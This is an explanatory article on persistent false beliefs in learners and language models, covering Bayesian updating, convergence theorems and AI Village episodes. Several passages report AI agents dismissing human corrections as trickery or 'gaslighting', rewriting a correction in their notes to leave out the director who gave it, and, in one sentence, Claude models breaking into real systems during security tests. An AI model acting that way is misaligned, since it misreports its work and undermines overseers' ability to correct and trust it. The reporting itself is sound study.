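# Persistent false beliefs in learning systems and trained language models

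## What is a persistent false belief, and how does it differ from an error or a hallucination?

A persistent false belief is a false belief that a system keeps, and keeps acting on, after receiving evidence that should have removed it. The system can be a person, a statistical procedure that estimates a quantity from data, or a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to act as an assistant). Such a belief can persist for several reasons. The system may be unable to consider the true hypothesis, or it may explain away contrary evidence. Its own choices may keep it from encountering evidence that would correct the belief, or it may treat its earlier outputs as new evidence.

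In a well-known case from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, a day early. The model's training text ended in 2024, and it assumed that was the current year. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* retells Karpathy's account. He told the model that the date was 17 November 2025, then showed it news articles, images and search results. The model replied that he was trying to trick it, called the material AI-generated, and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised.

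This is one user's anecdote, and Gemini 3's suspicion had some basis, since users can paste anything into a chat and a model may have no way to check it. But Gemini 3 was wrong to treat a date later than its training text as a sign of fraud. Such dates should be expected, because people always use a model after its training text ends.

### What "belief" can mean for a model

A model's "belief" can mean what it asserts, what it acts on, the probability it gives to a claim, or what its internal states represent, and these can differ. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model answered correctly and plainly, but its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) treated the search results behind that answer as "alternate reality or satire" because they carried dates in 2026.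 The answer alone would suggest that the model had the year right, but the reasoning suggests that it was playing along with a scenario it didn't think was real.

Even the reasoning that users see may differ from what the model wrote. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, suspect that a separate, smaller model rewrites Gemini's reasoning before anyone sees it.

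*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about inferring a model's belief from a single assertion, even though assertion looks like the easiest of these to use because people normally believe what they assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The researchers tried such sentences on twelve models. Most ranked them as people do, between ordinary sentences and contradictions, and most accepted them far more readily when the imagined speaker was only reading aloud from a worksheet. But the models' answers about what a speaker in a given state of mind could say did not fit with their answers about what state of mind lay behind a given sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences,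 and not as a requirement on speakers.

Many answers together are a better guide to what a model believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about a probability and others about a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case, then used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, a single direct question about the probability recovered over 90 per cent of that predictive power. Weaker models were much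 less coherent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. So in capable models, assertions, actions and stated probabilities mostly agree, at least on yes-or-no questions that take one step to answer. Smolin and Wilder did not test long tasks.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, cites Othello-GPT, a model whose internal activity tracks the board in the game Othello. But the benchmark measures belief from a model's answers, by checking whether it answers related questions consistently. Larger models are consistent more often.

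Researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "it is 2024" has not even made a false statement. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the view that models represent the world against the objection that a system that receives only text cannot understand anything outside it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition,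 which more experiments on models may not settle.

We can study false beliefs in language models without settling whether models really have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves that question open. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) looks only at whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. A similar working definition is that a system believes a claim to the degree that treating the claim as its view predicts what it asserts, how it reasons and what it does, across differently worded prompts. Readers who think that models have no beliefs can substitute "quasi-belief" throughout without affecting the argument.

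### How far evidence should move a belief

The definition of a persistent false belief contains the word "should", and that needs a standard. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence changes the probability of a claim, supplies one. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

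The prior is the probability the learner assigns to the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. The two quantities in the brackets are likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the learner's observations under each hypothesis.

A false belief is persistent when a system's confidence in it stays well above the level supported by the evidence the system has received. Suppose a software agent wrongly believes, with 90 per cent confidence, that the "submit" button on a web page is broken. Three users then independently report that the button worked for them. Buttons sometimes fail for one person and not another, so assume each report is only three times as likely if the button works as if it is broken. Each report then divides the agent's odds by three, from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 3. The agent's confidence should now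 be 25 per cent. If it is still 85 per cent, and the agent still refuses to click the button, the agent has a persistent false belief.

The result depends on whether the reports are independent and on the agent's prior. If all three users were repeating one person's remark, they count as a single observation, and the odds should stop at 3 to 1. An agent that began at 999 to 1 in favour of the false belief should still be at 37 to 1, or about 97 per cent, after three independent reports. It would be wrong despite having handled the evidence perfectly, because the fault is in its prior. Ten more such reports would bring its odds far below even.

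The likelihoods leave a larger loophole. An agent that thinks the three users would say the button worked whether or not it did can give their reports no weight without breaking the rule. Gemini 3 did the same in its replies to Karpathy when it dismissed news articles, which would be strong evidence about the date if real, as forgeries.

### Four cases that resemble it

Most false beliefs are ordinary errors, which a system corrects when it encounters the facts. Agents regularly do this in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents built on models from several companies get their own computers, a shared chat and open-ended goals. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that when something an agent sees does not match what it thinks it did, it can check its log of actions, and within a session it often does.

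A hallucination, in the usual sense for language models, is a false statement that a model presents as fact, whether or not it would stick to the statement when challenged. If a model is asked for an obscure person's birthday in three new conversations, it may give three different dates with equal confidence. All three may be false, but the model doesn't believe any particular one. Hallucinations can become persistent, though. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's o3, an agent in the AI Village, hallucinated a contact list of 93 people. The other agents agreed with o3 until they all believed the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours to it.

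A model can also be right to keep its belief when challenged. If it gives odds of a million to one in favor of Madrid being the capital of Spain, and a user insists that the capital is Barcelona, that insistence might be at most ten times likelier if the user were right than if the user were wrong. The odds would still be at least 100,000 to one in favor of Madrid. From the outside, this looks the same as stubbornness, and we can distinguish the two only by weighing the evidence on each side.

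The opposite fault is to abandon a belief without new evidence. Sokol and colleagues got some models released by October 2025 to accept Barcelona as the capital by first establishing that the user and model were "friends" and that friends trust each other. An appeal to friendship is equally likely whichever city is the capital, so it should not have changed the odds.

Unlike all these, a persistent false belief is a false claim that a system keeps, with little or no change, despite real evidence against it. The longest-running example on record may be Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief, in the AI Village, that its computer was faulty, when mostly it was misclicking. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who watched the Village as outsiders and do not offer their account as rigorous science, describe how Gemini led other agents through a week of debugging in which they "documented" 26 bugs. The project's director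 then told the agents that the trouble was mainly user error. Gemini seemed to correct its belief, writing in its notes that its whole list of named failures rested on its own mistakes. But during a chess tournament it again reported "game-breaking bugs", and it quit when the staff suggested workarounds. In 2026 it wrote a manifesto offering "irrefutable proof" of a hostile, intelligent adversary inside the system.

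*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses the term "belief inertia" for the tendency of embodied agents (models that act in a physical or simulated space) to stick to prior beliefs despite explicit observations to the contrary. Making the agents estimate, verify and update their beliefs as a separate step improved their performance on several benchmarks.

### The comparison with delusion

People who write about language models often borrow the word "delusion" from psychiatry, where it refers to beliefs that evidence does not shift. The glossary of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that a person firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious, incontrovertible proof to the contrary. The definition excludes beliefs that other members of the person's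 culture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Delusion*, points out that the manual elsewhere calls delusions "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", without requiring them to be false.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of the glossary's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) notes that a delusion of jealousy can be true, since the person's spouse may happen to be unfaithful. It also lists objections by the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart, including that the definition wrongly excludes "I have no bodily organs", which seems to be a delusion but is not about external reality. Sullivan-Bissett adds that some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice, so it is unclear what would count as incontrovertible proof against them. There is also dispute over whether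 delusions are beliefs at all, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence and guide action, and delusions often do neither. The debate over language models is therefore not unusual in lacking an agreed account of belief.

Some research portrays deluded people as ignoring new evidence because their existing beliefs are too entrenched. Other research portrays them as overreacting to evidence too weak to convince anyone else. These accounts seem to conflict, because in Bayesian terms the prior has too much influence in the first and too little in the second.

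Much of the case for overreaction comes from the beads task. An experimenter draws beads from one of two hidden jars. One jar has 80 per cent of its beads in one colour and 20 per cent in another, and the other jar has the reverse. Participants say when they are confident which jar the beads come from. People with delusions tend to ask for fewer beads, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. Two beads of the same colour already give odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, so deciding early can be reasonable. Sullivan-Bissett reports a 2023 analysis in which the link between jumping to conclusions and delusion-like beliefs shrank severely or vanished once the researchers removed careless participants. One way to ease the puzzle is to treat forming a belief and keeping it as separate processes. Some theorists hold that we need to explain why a person maintains a delusion against overwhelming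 evidence, rather than why she arrives at it.

Language models can behave like people with delusions by keeping a claim despite contrary evidence, but the causes may differ. Many accounts of delusion begin with an abnormal experience. A man with Capgras delusion, for example, looks at his wife without the usual feeling of familiarity and concludes that an impostor has replaced her. Gemini 3's false belief came only from old training text. The exemption for beliefs shared within a culture also has no obvious counterpart in models, and clinicians see delusions alongside distress and impaired functioning, which nobody has established in a model. High confidence alone does not make an error a delusion, because the model may never have seen contrary evidence, though some researchers use the word for any high-confidence error. "Persistent false belief" is the safer term because it does not imply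 a diagnosis.

A person's memory also carries over from day to day, whereas a language model can hold a view in one conversation and show no sign of it in the next.

### Where a language model can hold a belief

Part of what a model believes is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use it. Evidence in a conversation can outweigh such a belief during that conversation, but the next one starts with the original belief. Doubt about the date follows this pattern. Karpathy's model accepted within one session that the year was 2025, but three months later Gemini 3 Pro still treated the news as fictional in its reasoning.

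*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, investigates the source of this "date confusion", defined as any statement in Gemini's reasoning or answers that doubts the year is 2026. The researchers measured it with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. They then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on 10,000 prompts with different sets of example answers. The trained model doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they came from other companies' models. Every run used the same base model, so the age of its original training text cannot be the whole explanation.

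A small group of prompts, the 734 where an answer mentioned a date, mattered most. The confusion went away when the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's, but it stayed when they deleted the prompts. They do not know exactly why.

A belief can also be held in the context, the text available to a model during one task, including its own earlier output. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about a case several times, then drew several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from which reasoning it had already written. Two runs with the same weights and the same facts can therefore reach different views, and each can stay consistent with its own. Such a belief normally ends with the context, unless something saves it elsewhere.

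Systems that work for days use external notes to copy information from one context to the next. Because a context can hold only so much, they save what they need in files or replace a long context with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. After every 40 actions, an AI Village agent decides what to add to its memory file and summarises the file if it has grown too long, then reads the result at the start of the next session. Kozobarich describes how a note such as "I verified before reporting" is kept while the doubts around it are lost, so the next session takes the conclusion as given.

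Agents can distort corrections in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro did not believe the director when told that its bugs were user error, and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them. When the volunteer could not, Gemini wrote in its notes that it had disproved the bugs itself, and did not mention the director. On another occasion, several agents hallucinated a document and searched for it for a day. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took this for gaslighting. One agent later wrote a history of the Village that describes this as the moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements.

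Notes are also the easiest of these places to repair, since anyone can open the file and read it. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights that keeps its beliefs about its surroundings in an external store. Each belief is linked to the evidence for it, and the agent can revise, narrow or retire the belief when later evidence conflicts with it.

It is often hard to tell whether a false belief comes from a model's weights or its saved notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had logged repeated interface errors in its memory, and Tekofsky points out that the log led it to expect the next misclick to be a bug too. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy with the same weights and empty notes would have formed the same expectation, because the Village has only ever run one copy.

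In a later episode, described in AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the other agents took nine minutes to talk Gemini 2.5 Pro out of believing in a hostile adversary. The correction went into its notes and was still there a week later. The belief did not return, but the agent kept misclicking and calling the results bugs. The belief in the adversary seems to have been stored in the notes, where it could be corrected, while the habit of blaming the machine may well be in the weights.

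## Does enough evidence always lead a learner to the truth?

Mathematicians have proved that a learner that follows Bayes' rule, and observes data without influencing what it sees, will almost certainly reach the truth if the data keep coming and two conditions hold. The learner must give the true hypothesis some probability from the start, and the true hypothesis must make different predictions from its rivals. If either condition fails, the learner can keep a false belief however much data it sees, and more data sometimes strengthens that belief.

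### How a watching learner reaches the truth

The beads task is a case where enough evidence does lead a learner to the truth. Suppose the beads are red and blue, and the experimenter keeps drawing from the same jar, putting each bead back. A red bead multiplies the odds on the mostly red jar by four and a blue bead divides them by four, so only the surplus of red over blue matters. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that in any set-up of this form, a learner that starts with some doubt ends up certain of the right answer. A learner that starts at a million to one against the mostly red jar reaches even odds after seeing ten more red beads than blue. If the jar really is mostly red, that takes about 17 draws. After 100 draws the surplus is about 60, which multiplies the original odds by roughly 10³⁶.

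The mathematician Joseph Doob published a far more general version in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof and lists the conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one unchanging source, one of the learner's hypotheses must describe that source correctly, and no two hypotheses may give the same probabilities to every observation. Under these conditions, the learner's probability concentrates around the true hypothesis as observations accumulate, unless the truth lies in a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability was zero.

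In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about two learners who start with different priors and see the same data. If the second learner gives some probability to everything the first considers possible, the first can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will eventually agree. If the condition holds in both directions, both can be certain of it. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that agreement essentially requires this condition.

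QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent. The coin's real rate is 65 per cent. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. Their long-run forecasts converge more slowly. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event is still 23 points, down from 99. In other simulated runs, agreement took longest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had thought such coins extremely unlikely. The theorems guarantee only what happens in the limit, so a learner with a bad prior may need more data than it will ever get.

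Learners can also agree and still be wrong. For example, two learners who are certain of the same false claim agree from the start. According to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, on its usual Bayesian reading, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs.

### When the truth starts with no probability

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Enough reports to the contrary would therefore persuade even the agent that began at 999 to 1 in favour of the button being broken. An agent that starts out completely certain will never change its mind, because it gives the alternative odds of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

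In an example from QuantEcon, one learner is certain that a coin's heads rate is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Neither ever changes its forecast, whatever the coin does. This is consistent with Doob's theorem, which makes an exception for possibilities to which the learner gave zero probability, and each learner gave zero probability to every rate but its own. Critics have complained that the exception can therefore cover almost everything. Miller attributes this to badly chosen priors, since a prior that spreads some probability everywhere usually leaves a negligible set of exceptions. But Miller concedes that the theorem can't be used to determine whether the learner will succeed for any particular truth.

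The statistician Dennis Lindley's remedy was to reserve priors of exactly 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule has little downside, because evidence can overturn even a prior of one in a million, as about 17 draws did in the jar example.

When a quantity varies continuously, a learner can find its true value despite giving that exact value zero prior probability. The sceptic and the optimist spread their priors smoothly over all heads rates, so each gave zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.65. They found it because they gave some probability to every small range around it.

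A prior that gives probability to values all around the right one is usually enough when a few numbers describe the unknown, but it can fail when the learner must also work out something open-ended, such as the shape of a distribution. QuantEcon cites a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about a learner that estimates the centre of a distribution without knowing the shape of the errors around it. Even with such a prior, the learner can settle on the wrong answer. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) says that examples of this kind convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods could not be trusted in such problems, but concludes only that the prior must meet stricter conditions than Doob's.

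### When two hypotheses predict the same data

If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, no observation can change the odds between them, so the learner keeps whatever preference it started with.

The economist David Jin's *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (October 2026) shows that this answer is incomplete when each explanation covers a range of hypotheses. Jin's main example is a worker who wonders why her career has stalled. Her ability and her circumstances each have a value between 0 and 1, and her job has a threshold, say 0.5. She sees two noisy measures of how she is doing. The first averages ability × (circumstances − threshold), the second averages ability × (ability − circumstances), and both averages are zero. Two explanations fit this perfectly. Either she has no ability, whatever her circumstances, or her ability and circumstances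 are both exactly 0.5.

Jin proves that she comes to blame herself. After many observations, only hypotheses that fit almost perfectly keep much probability. Those with almost no ability form a strip, since circumstances can take any value, and the strip's width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Those with ability and circumstances both close to 0.5 form a small disc, whose area shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations. So a hundred times as much data makes the odds on self-blame about ten times higher. This happens even if her ability is 0.5 and her circumstances are cancelling it out. Doob's theorem doesn't rule this out, because many of her hypotheses predict the same data.

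Jin applies the same reasoning to an analyst who sorts a population into types and allows for more types than exist. The data fit equally well whether the extra types are empty or duplicate real ones. If the analyst measures only one characteristic of each person, she comes to believe that all the types she allowed for exist, but if she measures three or more, she correctly concludes that the extra ones are empty. Her forecasts are right in both cases, so the false belief does no harm until she has to act on the number of types.

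### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A misspecified learner is one whose set of possible hypotheses does not include the truth. It cannot converge on the truth, so it normally converges on whichever available hypothesis is closest. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a coin with a true heads rate *p* and a hypothesis *q* is

D = *p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

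With more than two outcomes, each outcome has one such term. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. It measures the average evidence each observation provides for the truth over the hypothesis.

Suppose the coin is fair, and a learner allows only a heads rate of 0.3 or 0.6, which it considers equally likely at first. The divergences are:

- for 0.3: 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) = 0.087
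- for 0.6: 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.020

The rate of 0.6 is closer, and on average each flip adds the difference, 0.067, to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. After 100 flips the expected log odds are 6.7, or odds of about 800 to 1. As a check, a head doubles the odds on 0.6 and a tail multiplies them by 4/7, so one head and one tail multiply them by 8/7, and fifty such pairs multiply them by about 800.

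After 100 flips, luck still matters. A run with 45 heads leaves the odds on 0.6 at only 1.5 to 1, and in about 14 per cent of runs there are so few heads that the learner prefers 0.3. After 1,000 flips, the chance that it prefers 0.3 is about one in 3,000, and the typical odds on 0.6 are 10²⁹ to 1. More data has made the learner almost certain of a false value. It would pay 59p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and lose 9p a flip on average.

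The data clearly indicate that something is wrong, because a coin with a heads rate of 0.6 would give 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 flips only about once in ten billion attempts. But Bayes' rule only compares the available hypotheses with each other, so it will favor a hypothesis that fits terribly if the others fit worse. If the learner had also considered a fair coin, with prior odds of a million to one against it compared with 0.6, the two hypotheses would have become equally probable after about 680 flips.

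The closest hypothesis by this measure can be numerically further from the truth than another. If a coin lands heads 10 per cent of the time and the learner allows only 1 per cent or 25 per cent, it settles on 25 per cent. The divergence is 0.073 for 25 per cent and 0.145 for 1 per cent, because divergence rises sharply when a hypothesis treats something that happens regularly as nearly impossible.

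Berk (1966) proved the general theorem in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the learner's probability ends up within the set of hypotheses closest to the truth. If there are several, the learner may never settle on one. For example, suppose a learner sees flips of a fair coin but allows only 0.4 or 0.6 as the probability of heads, which are equally close to the truth. Its odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, which wanders back and forth forever. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 either way is typical, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The learner is therefore usually almost certain of one rate, but which rate that is keeps changing.

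Later work has extended Berk's theorem and tightened its conditions. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version for problems where no finite list of numbers describes the unknown. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the learner needs more than a prior that allows for hypotheses near the closest one to settle on that closest hypothesis. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions affect their data, in which case the closest hypothesis can change with what the learner does.

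### When a tiny error changes the conclusion

A learner whose hypotheses are almost right often ends up with beliefs that are almost right. For example, a learner that considers only 0.3 and 0.51 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads will settle on 0.51, an error that rarely matters. But Jin constructs a case where an arbitrarily small misspecification changes which explanation the learner settles on.

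This case is a variant of the stalled career. The two formulas now cube the differences, so small shortfalls barely affect the worker's results. Many hypotheses close to 0.5 and 0.5 therefore fit almost perfectly, which is enough to reverse the earlier result and make her blame her circumstances. Jin then adds a third measure. The worker assumes that any mismatch between her ability and her circumstances lowers it below zero, and that nothing can raise it above zero. She still blames her circumstances if its true average is exactly zero, but she ends up blaming herself if the average is above zero by any amount.

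Both explanations fit equally well before and after the change, but the change affects how well nearby hypotheses fit. Since the worker sees slightly better results than she thought possible, any hypothesis that predicts a penalty for mismatch now fits less well. Hypotheses close to 0.5 and 0.5 mostly predict a small penalty, so they lose probability faster than hypotheses that assume almost no ability, which are barely affected.

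This result concerns unlimited data, and the effect builds very slowly. By Jin's formulas, a million times as much data multiplies the odds on blaming circumstances by only about three when there is no misspecification, and the odds on self-blame by about ten when there is. A tiny error also takes a lot of data to detect. If the third measure averages 0.001 above zero, with a standard deviation of 1, detecting the excess takes around a million observations. So the example does not imply that real learners often switch explanations because of trivial errors, though it does rule out any general guarantee that a nearly correct set of hypotheses leads to a nearly correct explanation.

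### What the theorems imply for neural networks

These theorems describe a learner that keeps a probability for every hypothesis and updates them all by Bayes' rule. Neural network training instead usually adjusts a single set of weights in small steps to make the training data more probable, so neither Doob's theorem nor Berk's guarantees where those steps will end.

Something like Berk's result still applies, because it does not depend on Bayes' rule. A language model's initial training rewards it for giving high probability to the text that comes next. With unlimited text, the weights that do best are those with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the source of the text. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* cites a 1982 result by Halbert White that links the same divergence to a standard method of fitting a single best hypothesis. If no setting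 of the weights can capture a pattern, more data of the same kind can at best lead the model to the closest wrong answer, as with the coin.

The "truth" in these theorems is also just the process that produces the data. For a language model in its initial training, that process is people writing, and people write many false things. If most of the text on a subject repeats a myth, a model that predicts the text perfectly will repeat the myth too, even if it meets all of Doob's conditions.

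Hypotheses that predict the same data are common in neural networks, since many different settings of the weights give identical predictions. Jin analyzes a tiny network that predicts a bank's profit on a loan. It adds up an applicant's characteristics, each multiplied by its own weight, and passes the sum through one unit with an output weight. If profits average zero for every applicant, the network can predict this with an output weight of zero or with zero weights on all the characteristics. A Bayesian learner settles on the zero output weight, which requires only one number to be exactly right. But Jin's proof assumes a Bayesian learner, so it does not show that ordinary training would choose the same weights.

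A language model normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so it has no exact counterpart to a zero prior. Evidence may still fail to change its beliefs, because it need not raise the probability of a claim as fast as Bayes' rule would. Its weights also stay fixed during a conversation, so the theorems do not predict how a hundred documents that contradict its beliefs would affect them, and only experiments can show this.

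## How can a learner explain away evidence against a false belief?

A belief usually yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions about instruments, witnesses and circumstances, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If a prediction fails, the belief or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure does not show which. A learner can therefore keep the belief and reject one of the assumptions. This point is called the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who made it about physics, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge. For example, Gemini 3 kept its belief that the year was 2024 by rejecting the assumption that the news articles Karpathy showed it were genuine.

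Blaming an auxiliary is sometimes right. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. They calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the orbit, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then tried to explain a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. There is no such planet, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without one.

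Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so the reasoning alone could not show which planet was real. It often helps to test the auxiliary separately. In the 1920s, researchers in Pettersson's laboratory reported seeing flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, while researchers in Rutherford's laboratory, running similar experiments, did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen under conditions that ruled out particles, and they reported just as many flashes.

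### How Bayes' rule divides the blame

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each combination of main belief and auxiliary assumption, then updates them all when evidence arrives. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that the year is 2024 and, independently, 60 per cent confident that whatever a user shows it is genuine. These numbers are invented, since nobody measured Gemini 3's. The user then shows it a news article dated November 2025, which rules out the combination in which the year is 2024 and the article is genuine.

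The result depends on how well the other three combinations predict the article. In the first case below, each of them gives it a probability of 0.5. In the second, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a trickster producing such an article, and 0.3 to a user who really lived in a later year doing so.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood, case 1 | Posterior, case 1 | Likelihood, case 2 | Posterior, case 2 |
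|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, genuine | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024, fake | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Later year, genuine | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Later year, fake | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

In the first case, the main belief falls only from 0.90 to 0.78, while the auxiliary falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The auxiliary falls further because its starting probability was lower. In the second case, the main belief rises to 0.92. The article is evidence of a trick because, under the model's assumptions, tricksters are more likely than honest users to show articles like this. The model has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but a true report has increased its confidence in a false belief.

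The first case follows a formula that Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the usual Bayesian answer to Duhem and Quine begs the question and offers another. If *h* is the prior for the main belief and *a* the prior for the auxiliary, then

posterior for the main belief = *h* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* × *h*)

With *h* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.6, this gives 0.78. If the model had been 99 per cent sure that the article was genuine, its belief in 2024 would have fallen to 0.08. So the more a learner expects its sources to deceive it, the less their evidence weakens its false belief.

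The excuse also has to predict the evidence well. If a trickster would show such an article only 10 per cent of the time, and the other possibilities stay at 50 per cent, the belief in 2024 drops to 0.42. Gershman therefore identifies two habits that make beliefs robust: considering only a few auxiliaries likely, and preferring auxiliaries that make the evidence nearly certain. Experiments suggest that people have both habits. For example, four-year-olds who see a cause work only some of the time tend to infer that something hidden is blocking it, rather than that it works at random.

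### One excuse or many

More evidence weakens a false belief only if the learner needs a new explanation to dismiss it. Suppose three articles come from three unrelated sources, each of which the model trusts at 60 per cent, and the likelihoods are those of the first case. The belief that the year is 2024 can then be true only if all three articles were faked separately, and its probability falls to 0.78, then 0.59, then 0.37. But if all three come from one user whom the model already suspects, the first article lowers the probability to 0.78 and the other two leave it unchanged, because the same suspicion explains them all. With the likelihoods of the second case, the probability rises to 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99.

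People can similarly keep a stereotype by treating the few people who don't fit it as exceptions. In an experiment by Weber and Crocker that Gershman describes, people revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many members of a group than when they were concentrated in a few. A conspiracy theory can even explain away the people who debunk it, since a powerful enough conspiracy could have recruited them.

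This may be why Gemini 3 gave up its false belief when Karpathy turned on its search tool. The search results did not come from him, so his supposed trickery could not explain them. But a learner can also extend an excuse to a new source, as when Gemini 3 Pro took dated search results for satire or an alternate reality. The excuse "This is only a simulation" is broader still, and may have misled Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests in 2026.

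People seem to adjust how much they learn from evidence according to their auxiliary hypotheses. Gershman and colleagues had volunteers play prospectors choosing between two mines. Some volunteers knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly swapped a mine's contents for gold, and others that a bandit sometimes swapped them for rocks. Volunteers learned more from rocks when the tycoon could interfere than when the bandit could, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. They also tended towards optimism overall. This is fairly good evidence for one prediction of the theory, but a full test would need to measure people's priors, likelihoods and available hypotheses separately, and Gershman knew of no systematic study that had done so.

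### When a belief colours the evidence

In the calculations so far, the learner takes in the evidence accurately and then infers its cause. A belief can also distort evidence before the learner uses it. Some writers call a belief that survives this way a trapped prior, and their usual example is a phobia.

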